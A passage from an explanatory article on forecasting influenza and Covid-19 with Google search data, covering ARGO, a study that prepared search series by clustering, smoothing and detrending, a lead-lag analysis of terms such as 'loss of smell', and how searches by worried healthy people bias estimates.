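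In 2015, shortly before Google announced that it would close the service, its team published a method that used past influenza data. Others have extended ARGO to smaller areas, where search data are noisier. In *Accurate regional influenza epidemics tracking using Internet search data*, Ning, Yang and Kou (2019) combined national and regional searches and reduced the error by 30 per cent relative to the best alternative they tested. The alternatives included other models that used internet data, so that figure measures an improvement in method rather than what searches add to official data.

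### Hospital admissions, 2022 to 2024

ARGO was built on better search data than forecasters can get today, because Google Correlate has closed and the weekly series now contain many more zeros. Djorno and colleagues tested whether Google's public search index could still help. They forecast weekly US hospital admissions for influenza one week ahead, from 17 October 2022 to 27 April 2024. They compared a baseline time-series model that used only past admissions with one that also used as many as 35 search series for each state.

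They prepared the search data in three steps:

1. **Clustering.** They kept terms with few zeros as they were, grouped sparser ones whose series moved together, and asked Google for the combined searches of each group. In Tennessee, "cold virus", "high fever" and "symptoms of pneumonia" had zeros in 96, 63 and 86 per cent of weeks. Their combined series had zeros in 40 per cent.
2. **Smoothing.** They fitted a smooth curve to a window of past weeks and kept only its last point, then moved the window forward a week. Smoothing the whole series at once would have let later weeks influence earlier values, which no forecaster could have done at the time.
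3. **Detrending.** Where a series had a long-term trend, they estimated it from the training period and subtracted it, or used weekly changes instead.

Step 2 chooses the curve f that minimises

Σ [x(t) − f(t)]² + λ·∫ [f″(t)]² dt

The first term keeps the curve close to the data and the second penalises bends. A large λ gives a smoother curve but flattens real peaks, so they capped its value.

The table shows the mean squared error divided by that of the benchmark.

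| Search data added to the model | National | States |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1.54 | 1.22 |
| Clustered | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Clustered and smoothed | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Clustered, smoothed and detrended | 0.42 | 0.76 |

The forecasts were worse with raw search data than with no search data. Fully prepared data cut the squared error by 58 per cent nationally and 24 per cent across the states, which reduces the typical error by about 35 and 13 per cent. Clustering accounts for most of the improvement over raw data at both levels, which suggests that zeros and sampling noise were the main problem.

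The national result is based on only 80 weeks and two influenza seasons. A test of average errors found no significant difference (p = 0.37), and the Diebold–Mariano statistic of 1.73 is significant at the 5 per cent level only because the test was one-sided. The state results showed improvements in 88 per cent of states and had a much lower p-value, about three in a million. However, that p-value was calculated as if the 51 places were independent, although influenza rises and falls in most of them together.

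The search terms may also reflect hindsight, because they came from Google's lists of related searches for the whole period since 2004. Hospitals have had to report influenza admissions only since February 2022, so much of the earlier data used to train the model was estimated from other surveillance data.

The 58 and 24 per cent figures come from the preprint and are results from one simple model at one horizon. In a revised version, published in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2026, Djorno and colleagues forecast up to three weeks ahead with several statistical and machine-learning models. Its abstract gives no percentages, but reports that prepared search data improve accuracy and that raw data "often" make statistical models worse, a more cautious claim than the preprint's.

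### Do searches lead Covid-19 cases or follow them?

A search series can track an epidemic closely because sick people search before they enter the statistics, or because healthy people search after they hear about rising cases. Only the first gives a forecaster an early signal. Using the joined daily search data described earlier, Velichko and Mahmoud tested whether each series helped predict the other in eight pairs. They forecast the official series from its own last 14 days, then added the last 14 days of searches. They then repeated the test with the two series swapped. They ran both tests for forecasts 1 to 14 days ahead, in overlapping 400-day windows.

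The table converts their average results into relative errors, so a value below 1 means that adding the other series helped.

| Search term | Official series | Searches used to forecast the official series | Official series used to forecast searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| "covid symptoms" (US) | Hospital patients | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| "covid test" (US) | Share of tests positive | 1.07 | 0.98 |
| "loss of smell" (US) | New cases | 0.90 | 1.02 |
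| "covid vaccine" (US) | Vaccinations | 0.97 | 1.16 |
| "covid symptoms" (world) | New cases | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| "loss of smell" (world) | New cases | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| "lockdown" (US) | Strictness of restrictions | 0.99 | 1.23 |
| "flu" (US) | New Covid-19 cases | 1.15 | 1.24 |

Only searches for "loss of smell" in the United States gave a sizeable improvement. They cut the error by 10 per cent on average, with the reduction growing from about 1 per cent one day ahead to 18 per cent at 14 days. This makes sense because someone who loses their sense of smell may search at once, take a test some days later and appear in the case count later still. The same term improved forecasts of world cases in only 31 per cent of windows. Searches for "covid symptoms", which sound just as relevant, didn't help forecast hospital patients or world cases.

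The official series hardly ever improved forecasts of searches, but this does not show that searches came first. Search series have sudden spikes that are hard to forecast from anything, and each model was trained on only 223 days of data, so adding 14 predictors could easily make it worse. Velichko and Mahmoud conclude that information runs in both directions, because cases did affect how evenly the errors in forecasts of "loss of smell" searches were spread over their range. That effect is of little use to a forecaster if the errors do not get smaller.

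The reported gain for "loss of smell" in 64 per cent of windows is also weaker evidence than it seems, because neighbouring windows share 399 of their 400 days. All the results come from one pandemic, and the benchmark uses only the target's own past values.

### When healthy people search

Measures of illness are especially vulnerable to news because the healthy greatly outnumber the sick. Let I be the proportion of people who are ill, k the number of searches per ill person and m the number per healthy person. Total searches per person are then

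q = k·I + m·(1 − I)

Suppose that 5 per cent of people are ill and each makes one search, as do 1 per cent of healthy people. If news reports raise the share of healthy people who search to 5 per cent, total searches rise by 64 per cent. A model fitted in ordinary weeks would then estimate that 8.8 per cent of people were ill.

The problem may not show up in past data. In most winters, newspapers write more about influenza when more people have it, so searches prompted by worry and searches prompted by illness rise together, and the model appears to fit very well. The two stop rising together when a season is unusually alarming, which is also when health officials most need the estimate.

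Worry can also affect the official figures. Cook and colleagues note that in the first weeks of the 2009 pandemic, people seemed more willing to see a doctor about mild symptoms. The rise in doctor visits therefore reflected attention as well as infection, and a search model trained on those visits would reproduce the effect of that attention. Hospital admissions are probably a better target in this respect, since a worried person with mild symptoms is unlikely to be admitted.

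It helps to choose search terms that only sick people would type, but healthy people may later start typing them too. "Loss of smell" was a promising term early in the COVID-19 pandemic because few healthy people had any reason to look it up. Velichko and Mahmoud cite several studies in which these searches coincided with or followed the rise in cases, especially after media coverage made the symptom widely known.
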